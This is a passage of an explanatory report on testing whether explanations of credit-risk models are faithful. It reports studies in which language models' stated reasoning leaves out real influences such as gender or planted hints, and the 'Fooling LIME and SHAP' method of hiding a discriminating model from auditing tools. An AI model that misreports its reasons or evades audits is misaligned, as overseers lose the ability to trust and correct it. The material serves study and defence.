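A written rationale is often the easiest explanation to read, but it has the weakest connection to the recommendation. A language model generates this text a piece at a time to fit the prompt and the text so far, so the rationale need not draw on the computation behind the recommendation.

The language model and the risk model are often separate systems. If an analyst gives the language model just the distributor's file and the 14%, it can only supply plausible reasons. It might mention thin margins in food distribution even if the risk model has no data on margins.

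Analysts can give a language model better material by adding feature attributions to its prompt. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) describes a prompt containing borrowers' data and feature attributions from an XGBoost model. The prompt included the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted default risk as worked examples. The borrower with the highest predicted risk had a credit score of at least 765 on a scale that ends at 850, no delinquencies in the past two years, and a $16,000 small-business loan. Someone who saw only those facts could easily have defended a low risk estimate. The attributions therefore gave the language model information it could not have worked out from the borrower's record.

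A rationale built on attributions can still have the same gaps. A language model that receives the shares of 5 and 6 points could write a clear, accurate paragraph about two risk factors without mentioning that the danger lies in their combination. It could also add errors, such as a reason that appears nowhere in its input.

Even when one language model produces both the recommendation and the rationale, the rationale may not reflect how the model reached the recommendation. If the rationale comes afterwards, the model is writing reasons for an answer it has already given. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the answer, because later text depends on earlier text, but it may still omit something that affected the result.

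A rationale can address any question in the prompt, including why the bank should cut the line. The officer should therefore ask to see the prompt and the material supplied with it. If these contained no attribution, counterfactual or other output from the risk model, the rationale only comments on the distributor's file and is not evidence of what drove the 14%.

### Whether to explain an opaque model or replace it

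In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. Her proposed rule, as summarised in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), is that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The rule would probably keep opaque models out of nearly all such decisions, partly because it is so hard to prove that no such interpretable model exists.

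Rudin's case rests partly on the idea that a dataset often supports many models of about equal accuracy. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be interpretable. Babic and Cohen cite one example, a three-rule model that matched the accuracy of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, on data from Broward County, Florida.

Babic and Cohen call post-hoc explanation a bait and switch because people who ask for a model's reasons are given the workings of a second model built to imitate it. The second model can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. They compare the method to a court clerk who reads a morning's parole rulings, notices that every prisoner granted parole had a high school equivalency diploma, and tells a prisoner who was denied that the judge's reason was the lack of one.

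In their invented law school, a neural network misclassifies six of 150 applicants and a linear model misclassifies nine, so choosing the readable linear model means three more mistakes. But if the school uses the neural network and explains it with a linear approximation, an applicant with an entrance test score of 175 would conclude that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

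The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield defends explanations that don't match the model. She argues that a bank that rejects a loan application owes the applicant legitimate reasons that fit the data, such as a low income, even if those reasons didn't drive the decision. Babic and Cohen reply that people use reasons to plan. If the bank told the distributor that its margins were too low, the company might raise its prices without changing the model's estimate. They add that it is fair to demand more of designers than of judges, who may be unable to identify their own true motives, because designers can choose models whose reasons can be inspected.

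This criticism applies most strongly to LIME, which does substitute a second model. It applies less to counterfactuals produced by rerunning the bank's own model. Babic and Cohen mainly criticize LIME and similar methods, and they concede that letting people try different inputs has some limited benefits.

Babic and Cohen also do not call for a ban on opaque models. Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can't be more accurate than the best model overall and may be less accurate. This holds mathematically for the best possible models, but not necessarily for the ones a bank would obtain from limited data. Babic and Cohen conclude that an interpretable model should be the default unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. In criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, they would accept some loss of accuracy in return for visible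 reasons.

### When readability costs accuracy

How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model depends on which models researchers compare. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 credit-scoring methods, in which methods that combine many models gained 3 to 5 points in the chance of ranking a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays. Later work tested stronger interpretable models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven generalised additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets of rows and columns. Across 68,500 runs, it found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

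In a study of 90 datasets, the best opaque model was more accurate than the explainable models on about 69% of them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, which draws on that study, reports almost the reverse, that a more explainable model would have involved no loss of accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets. Most of the differences in the study were small, and only a few were very large. The study also set a strict standard for explainable models, allowing them no more than about seven rules, nodes or weights.

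The newest opaque models have changed the comparison. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results, dated 31 October 2026, for 99 methods on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark for tabular data. The table shows four of these methods. Kumo-Tabular ran on its default settings, while the other three had their settings tuned to each dataset.

| Method | Interpretable? | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
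|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost | No | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model | Yes | 949 | 35% |

Elo ratings, which originated in chess, measure how often one method beats another. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). By the same formula, XGBoost should beat the EBM about two times in three. The last column measures the size of the gap, which is small between XGBoost and the EBM. This supports the view that readable models perform nearly as well as the methods many banks already use. Kumo-Tabular, however, should beat the EBM about 99% of the time. It is a tabular foundation model, which learns from a large collection of other tables before it is applied to the user's data. The datasets come from many fields, so the gap on a bank's own loans could be larger or smaller.

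Researchers are trying to make this type of model easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies one such model, TabICL, to calculate each prediction as a weighted average of known outcomes, with weights that users can see. The modified version's accuracy on 55 datasets was within 0.2% of the original's. A credit officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards the 14%, but not why the model treated them as similar to the distributor. TabICL is also no longer among the leading models, with a rating of only 1,303 in the TabArena results.

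Requiring a readable model most clearly reduces accuracy on images, audio and video, where a single input may be one pixel with no meaning by itself. On tabular data, the loss depends on how the inputs combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate, but remain competitive on tables, especially small ones. The type of readable model can matter just as much. In *XNNTab* (2025), which scores models from 0 to 1, logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but fell far behind on another (0.358 against 0.974). A decision tree scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so most of the loss came from using a linear model rather than from requiring a readable one.

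A bank can't easily tell in advance which interpretable model will suit its data, so it would have to try several. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found a fairly predictable ranking for tasks that estimate a quantity. They found no stable ranking for sorting cases into two classes, such as default and repayment, and the characteristics of a dataset gave little guidance on which method to choose.

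A readable model is well suited to the distributor's case because the surprise comes from a single pair of inputs. An EBM with a term for that pair could represent it, as could a hybrid that *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* describes, which adds rules from decision trees to a logistic regression. If such a model also gave a risk near 14%, with a large contribution from the pair, the officer could show the committee a readable rule that leads to the same estimate. This would not independently confirm the estimate, since both models would have learned from the same loans, including any defaults that the bank's own cuts had caused. If the readable model gave a risk nearer 8%, the officer would have to find out whether the opaque model had found a real pattern that the simpler one could not express, or had fitted noise.

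## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

In the invented case, an analyst also gave a language model the distributor's file and the 14% and asked it for the reasons. The written rationale attributes the risk to a downturn in food distribution. The credit officers find this convincing because they have read about the downturn themselves. But the feature attribution had assigned the risk to the distributor's dependence on one buyer and its heavy month-end drawing, and none to the sector. The chief credit officer now has two explanations of the same number and needs to know which, if either, correctly states what drove it.

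### Faithful, plausible, stable and complete

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge might mistake it for the model's real reasoning in predicting that a defendant will reoffend. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that demand for user-friendly interfaces pushes language models towards more plausible explanations, and that this may make the explanations less faithful.

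Stability and completeness are separate from faithfulness. A method is stable if it gives the same explanation when someone runs it twice on the same case, so a rationale that mentions the sector downturn every time is stable even if the downturn had no influence. An explanation is complete if it covers everything that influenced the output. A rationale that mentions only the month-end drawing would be faithful about that factor but incomplete.

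The officers can't test faithfulness by judging whether the rationale sounds right. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need one. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't work either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model worked.

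A proper test compares the explanation with the model's behaviour. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, offer a definition that makes this measurable. For each factor C in a case x, they estimate a causal effect (CE), which is how much the model's answers change when only that factor changes. They also estimate an explanation-implied effect (EE), which is how often the model's explanations indicate that the factor mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

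CE(x, C) = average over other values c′ of D[P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x)]

F(x) = correlation between CE and EE across the factors in x

Here P is the probability of each answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. F runs from −1 to 1 and is high when explanations often mention the factors with large effects and rarely mention the others. A graded score makes sense because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, an explanation only approximates the model and so will be wrong about some inputs. They suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or group of cases.

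### Changing what the explanation cites and what it leaves out

The easiest test is to change the factor that the explanation cites, keep the rest of the record the same and run the model again. The table shows the results for the distributor, whose original estimate was 14%.

| Change to the record | New estimate | Fall in points | Cited in the rationale? | Share in the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
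| Sector growing, not shrinking | 14% | 0 | Yes | 0 points |
| Normal month-end drawing | 5% | 9 | No | 6 points |
| Less dependence on one buyer | 6% | 8 | No | 5 points |

The rationale fails in the first row. Before rejecting it, the analyst should check whether the downturn also reaches the model through other inputs, such as falling sales, and change those too. If the estimate is still 14%, the downturn did not drive it. If the estimate had fallen, the downturn would have influenced it, though it would not necessarily have been the main influence.

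The analyst should then change factors that the explanation leaves out, since omitting them implies that they don't matter. The rationale fails this test too, because normal drawing lowers the estimate by 9 points. Passing would have been only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because changing ten uncited factors one at a time doesn't test the eleventh, or pairs that matter only in combination.

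If the effects are measured as falls in points, the correlation is −0.99 for the rationale and above 0.99 for the attribution. But the attribution gives drawing 6 points, while normal drawing lowers the estimate by 9. The correlation does not reflect this gap because it measures only whether the numbers rise and fall together, not how large they are. The analyst therefore has to decide what an explanation means before choosing how to test it.

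Matton and colleagues found clearly unfaithful explanations when they changed factors that the explanations had not cited. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations usually cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

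The same pattern appeared in a test on medical exam questions that removed one piece of information at a time. In one question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. None of its explanations mentioned this, but all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect. Across 30 such questions, the average score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges were wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking of these now old models means little.

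### Repeating the explanation and comparing methods

The bank can easily repeat an explanation to see whether it changes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit applicant for whom software approximates SHAP values twice, using different random numbers, and produces two different sets of important features. The bank could also compare the distributor's explanation with one for an almost identical borrower. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this kind of check can disprove faithfulness with one inconsistent pair, but proving it would require checking a vast number of cases.

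An explanation method can give different answers on different days without being wrong. If a counterfactual method returns the month-end drawing on Monday and the dependence on one buyer on Tuesday, both answers are correct because changing either one would prevent the cut. But if an attribution method gives the drawing 6 points on Monday and 1 point on Tuesday, at least one figure is wrong, and the analyst should increase the number of samples before showing either figure to anyone.

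Attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, 21 of whom said they had often met such conflicts. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets, and disagreement tended to be stronger on German credit data with 20 features than on criminal justice data with seven. In a separate study, they showed practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

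A more recent credit-risk paper, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found the same problem. Eight features appeared in both SHAP's and LIME's top ten, but the model had only 17 features, so two random lists of ten would share about six. The order differed much more, with LIME ranking home ownership first and SHAP ranking it eleventh.

LIME and SHAP measure importance differently, so a disagreement between them does not show that either is wrong. A practical next step is to change the disputed factor and rerun the model. The same caution applies when researchers compare a language model's stated reasons with an attribution. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) makes this comparison for credit risk, treating the stated reasons as unverified claims, and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes a similar one for loan repayment and bankruptcy. A mismatch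 justifies a closer look, but SHAP values are an imperfect standard because they can hide a combination like the distributor's.

Agreement between explanation methods is limited evidence that they are faithful, because they can share a weakness. LIME and SHAP both work by running the model on altered records, many of which look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) how a dishonest developer could exploit this to hide discrimination. Their models included a detector that distinguished real records from altered ones. It sent real applicants to a part of the model that discriminated and altered records to a part that used a harmless factor.

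On the German credit data, the discriminating part of the model based its decisions entirely on gender, but LIME ranked the harmless factor, the loan rate as a share of income, as most important for 91% of the test applicants. The version designed to fool SHAP kept gender from ranking first for 85%. Disguising the model from LIME left its decision unchanged for every test applicant, while disguising it from SHAP changed the decision for 20%.

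Such an attack requires intent, so it is a bigger concern with a vendor's model than with one the bank built itself. A bank can make the attack harder by testing with realistic records, such as pairs of actual borrowers who are nearly identical except for the factor in question. The detector would treat these records as real, so the test would reveal the discrimination.

### Planting a known influence

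Another test works for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many now do. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint and keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted one. In these cases they know that the hint was at least one influence on the answer, so they count how often the written reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They biased the prompts, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned the bias. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this work and a larger 2025 study by Anthropic, which planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of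 the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long rationale is not a sign of faithfulness.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the hint, averaging 53.9% when the hint appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user. These rates are approximate, because three automatic scoring methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A business user who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that appears in the reasoning.

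Where the hint appears also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. They put it either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had supposedly retrieved, such as emails. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to follow it. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when they received a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

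This should concern the bank because a credit file is mostly retrieved material. Suppose it contains an email in which a senior manager complains about the bank's exposure to food companies. The email cannot have affected the 14%, which came from a separate risk model, but it could easily have led the language model to write about the sector. The analyst can test this by removing the email and generating the rationale again. To test the system more generally, the analyst should plant influences in documents like the email as well as in the prompt.

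Asking a language model for its reasons is a poor substitute for testing them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models. One sentence told the model to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The models usually left out the expected item, which they named more than 99% of the time without the insertion. When asked why it was missing, Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-8B 14%. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the rates fell to 18%, 5% and 1%. The models often gave unrelated reasons instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

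A hint's absence from an explanation is harder to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text has to leave things out. They tested this by generating many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for a small Gemma model, but below 50% for two Llama models. Generating more explanations made little difference when the hint was in the question's formatting or metadata. They also found that part of a hint's effect on the answer could pass through reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

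So a failed test proves that the text omitted a real influence, but not that the reasons it gave were false. This distinction matters less to the bank than to researchers. The risk committee will read one rationale, not 16, and if that rationale omits the main influence, it will mislead the committee even if its stated reasons are true. A pass proves only that the model disclosed this hint in this position.

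### Predicting the model's next answer

Planted hints also become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint gives researchers nothing to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

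score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from topics including employee turnover and bank marketing. Five other language models acted as the observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with scores from 11% to 37%.

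This is the best evidence that language models' explanations of their own answers contain real information, but observers still got about nine-tenths of the improvement when the explanation came from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The remaining tenth suggests that models have some access to their own reasons. The bank's rationale could not have even that advantage, because the language model did not produce the 14%.

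The average also doesn't show that between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was still 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

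### Deriving the decision from the stated reasons

Another approach is to build the system so that the recorded reasons produce the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that does this when matching patients to clinical trials. A language model first translates the trial's entry criteria into logical conditions and fills in each one from the patient's record, marking each value as observed, assumed under a stated policy, or unknown. A logic solver, software that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then decides whether the patient is eligible. Another solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. Finally, a language model puts the result into prose.

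The researchers tested ordinary language-model systems on that last kind of claim. They took patients whom a system had rejected, edited the records to remove the stated reasons for rejection and ran the system again. Depending on the system, which used GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, the decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who checked a sample of the edits found about 80% of them valid. Even if every faulty edit left the decision unchanged, the best system would have reversed its decision in only about 81% of the valid cases. VERDICT is built so that its decision always reverses when its stated conditions change, as long as the facts are already in logical form.

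This did not make VERDICT less accurate. On 552 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT with GPT-4.1 was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best system that used only a language model. VERDICT's mistakes come from the steps before the solver. On a second set of 363 pairs, the researchers traced 59 disagreements with the official labels. In 31 of them, VERDICT had filled in missing information differently from the labels, and in 10 it had misread the text.

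A design like this suits decisions that follow written rules, such as whether a loan meets the bank's lending policy. It could derive the $8 million limit from the 14%, the policy and any guarantees, and state exactly which change would restore the full line. It could not explain the 14% itself, which comes from patterns in past loans rather than written rules. The language model would still have to read the documents, and if it mistook an expired guarantee for a current one, the solver would derive the wrong limit even though its logic was valid. The language model would also write the final text, so someone should check it against the solver's record.

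### A faithful account of a bad rule

Before Slack and colleagues disguised their models, they ran LIME on one that predicted reoffending from race alone. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other factor a weight of zero. This explanation was entirely faithful to the model, even though predicting reoffending from race alone is indefensible.

The bank could be in a similar position. Suppose the analyst writes a new rationale, attributing the 14% to the combination of one dominant buyer and heavy month-end drawing, and stating that normal drawing would lower it to 5%. This rationale would pass when the analyst changed the cited factors. But the model may have learned the pattern from customers who defaulted because the bank had cut their credit lines. Rerunning the model can't reveal this, because its predictions would be the same whether the pattern came from real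 weakness in such companies or from the bank's own conduct. Martens and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy".

The faithful version at least points the officers to the right evidence, the bank's records of past borrowers with the same two features, whereas the original rationale would have led them to study the food industry.

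## Deciding whether an explanation is good enough to justify the decision

The chief credit officer now has an explanation of the 14% estimate that has passed its tests. The model treats the combination of the distributor's dependence on one buyer and its heavy month-end drawing as dangerous. The risk committee will want more, because it has to judge what the bank does about the estimate. The officer's account should cover why the model made this recommendation instead of the expected one, which factors drove the result and how the bank tested them, and why the pattern should hold for this customer. It should also cover the system's record on similar cases, what information the officers had that the model lacked, what would reverse the decision, and the limits of the evidence.

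### What the account should contain

The demand for a comparison comes from the social sciences. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of their research on explanation, uses the word "foil" for the outcome that people expected instead. For the credit officers, the foil is 2%. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), which draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton, comparing an outcome with its foil is often easier than listing every cause, because the explainer only has to understand the difference between the two cases. The explainer can leave out facts that both cases share. *Why this and not that?* (2025) notes that nobody would distinguish cats from dogs by saying that one can't fly. Likewise, thin margins don't explain the 14% if the food distributors that the bank considers safe have them too.

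A comparison also keeps the explanation short. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals. As the full explanations grew longer, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed the same. People who read the contrastive ones trusted the system more and felt they understood it better, but neither result shows that they judged it more accurately. In some scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system was behaving correctly than people given a full one. The paper recommends letting users name the foil, the alternative they want the decision compared with. This could prevent a misunderstanding at the bank. A committee member who accepts the 14% risk estimate but expected a smaller cut is asking about the rule that sets the limit, so explaining the estimate would not answer the question.

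The account should name only a few factors, but the bank must have tested them. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher Zerilli defends short explanations with the example of a council that bans tall buildings. The council could publish scans of its members' brains from before the vote, but residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that swayed the majority. Zerilli argues that an explanation meant to justify a decision is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict what the system would do with other inputs. Prediction matters because it verifies the explanation. If the cited factors were really at work, replaying the case with them should give the same result. Zerilli is more lenient than Rudin, since he accepts a simplified explanation that doesn't match the model's inner workings, as long as it tracks the model's behaviour at least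 as well as people's stated reasons track their own.

Only someone who knows the field can use such an explanation to judge the decision. Zerilli admits that even an expert may be unable to do so when the system relies on a counterintuitive correlation that existing knowledge can't explain. Similarly, Miller reports that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless they are also told what causes it.

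This puts pressure on the officer to supply a cause, and causes are easy to invent. Selbst and Barocas cite a finding that employees who installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The chief analytics officer of the company involved suggested that these employees were informed consumers who made active choices. That may be true, but, as with the wolves and the huskies, the opposite finding would have been just as easy to explain. For the distributor, a plausible cause is that its main buyer pays late, so the distributor borrows at the end of the month to cover its bills. The bank can check this against the distributor's sales ledger. Until it does, the officer should tell the committee that the cause is unconfirmed, so that the committee knows how much of the case rests on the model's past performance.

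The remaining demands exist so that other people can disagree. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) propose that justifications should be normative (stating the norms and values behind a system's use), argumentative (presenting more than one point of view), challengeable, and relational (suited to the relationship between the giver and the recipient). An account that omits what the officers knew, or what would change the bank's decision, gives a critic little to argue with. Theirs is a position paper, so these principles are proposals rather than findings. It mainly concerns public bodies making decisions about individuals.

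### Whether a reliable system needs explaining

Some philosophers would judge a result mainly by the system's record. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by an opaque system if the system is reliable, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

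Four kinds of evidence for a system's reliability come from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how they built it. They can also look at the system's history of successes and failures, and consult experts. The chief credit officer has some evidence of each kind, including the record of 200 past disagreements.

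Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem. A tool meant to reveal how an opaque model works is usually another algorithm, so its users need a reason to trust that one too. This objection, like Babic and Cohen's, is weaker when the bank simply reruns its own model with one input changed.

The philosopher Alex John London reaches a similar conclusion from the history of medicine. Doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and he argues that insisting on explanations at the expense of accuracy could leave diseases undiagnosed. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, responds to him and the other reliabilists. He agrees that outcomes matter, but points out that they usually depend on what a person does with the system's output. In one study he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time alone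 and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, recruiters put in less effort and did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one.

Buijsman adds that mistakes are harder to correct without knowing the reasons behind a decision. A customer who accepts the bank's facts but disputes its reasoning has to know what the reasoning was. Developers who can't tell why a system failed will struggle to fix the specific fault, so the same mistake may recur.

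His evidence that explanations would help is weaker. He concedes that common methods, such as feature attribution, have improved people's decisions little or not at all. He suspects this is because they don't give people any real understanding. That is plausible, but it leaves him relying on a few studies with explanations designed for a particular task. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, outcomes are no argument against it. The case for explanation would then depend on fairness, including people's ability to plan around decisions and speak up for themselves.

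The two sides disagree less than it seems. Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability justifies believing a result, but that reliability alone doesn't justify acting on it. They imagine a system that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups would be putting safety first.

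Practitioners mostly want explanations as well as oversight. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025) reports that 77% of the 30 experts on a panel run with Boston Consulting Group rejected the idea that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that without explainability, the human becomes a rubber stamp, and said explanations are especially vital when outcomes are unexpected. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, called AI explainability "a fallacy" because the systems have become so complex.

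The panel's answers are opinions, not evidence about results. Nasdaq's Douglas Hamilton said that people look for explanations that match their gut feeling or expertise. That would be a poor guide here, because the false story about a downturn in food distribution matched both, and a correct explanation of a counterintuitive recommendation may match neither.

### Using the model's history as a justification

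If nobody can explain why a pattern holds, a firm needs another way to decide whether to use it. Selbst and Barocas describe two default rules. Technical researchers tend to keep a strange pattern unless it is obviously wrong, while some legal scholars would presume against any pattern that nobody can make sense of, at least if the model disadvantages a protected group. Neither rule involves examining the particular pattern, so Selbst and Barocas propose looking at how and why people built the model.

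They illustrate this with an imagined lender whose model uses social media data. The data predict default reliably but have no intuitive link to it, and the model disadvantages Black applicants, who sue. When asked in court why the data are relevant, the engineer can only reply that "the data says so". If the law required an intuitive link, the lender would lose. It might have won if the engineer had made up a story about applicants having friends with bad credit, even knowing the story might have little to do with the real pattern.

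The engineer would have a better answer with records from the model's development. They might show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including the data reduced the disadvantage to Black applicants. Or they might show that more intuitive inputs would have worked equally well but were extremely expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas don't think either reason settles the case, and they find cost harder to assess, but a court could at least weigh both reasons.

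Useful records cover the firm's goals and constraints, what the model predicts, which data and inputs the team chose, which alternatives it rejected and why, and how staff use the output. In the invented case, they should show why the bank's rule sets an $8 million limit for a 14% risk and whether anyone considered a slower reduction. Some objections have little to do with the model. Selbst and Barocas note that a predatory lender could use a good default estimate to find vulnerable people and overcharge them.

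Records showing that a model was built carefully are weaker evidence than knowing what caused its recommendation. A careful team could still have trained the bank's model on defaults caused by the bank's own cuts. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full records. The records also need to be written during the work, because a development history written after a complaint can be as invented as the engineer's story.

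### What a firm can do without a good explanation

A firm can also limit what an unexplained system does. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) examines the Danish Business Authority, a government agency that registers companies and looks for fraud. One of its neural networks detects missing signatures on the documents people submit to found a company. Staff can't explain how the network reads an image, but they don't have to. If an applicant asks why the agency rejected a document, the case worker looks at it and replies that it isn't signed.

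Because fraud is harder to see, the agency's data scientists rejected a deep neural network for the system that flags suspicious new companies. They chose XGBoost, which could give case workers some idea of the most important factors. This made the system easier to explain, though still not interpretable. The data scientists reported that choosing more transparent models had usually reduced performance only slightly.

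The agency put limits on its systems at several points:

- **Inputs:** A tester discovered that the signature system would accept a picture of a wooden toy animal and classify it as a signed document. The agency added a filter to keep out anything that isn't a document.
- **Learning:** The systems don't learn continuously from new cases. Staff retrain them on data they have chosen, which makes changes in behaviour easier to trace but lets the systems fall behind when fraudsters change tactics.
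- **Uses:** Each system does one narrow job, so a fault affects a small area.
- **Authority:** No system makes a final decision about a citizen or an organisation. On some systems, case workers can raise or lower the threshold for an alert, or mute the model.

Asatiani and colleagues conclude that a firm may use an opaque system if its opacity adds minimal risk to people's wellbeing, no law requires an explanation of how it works, and the firm can contain its effects and have people control its output. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews with the agency's staff between 2018 and 2020, and one of the researchers had worked there. The evidence shows that an organisation can operate within these limits, but not how many errors the limits prevent.

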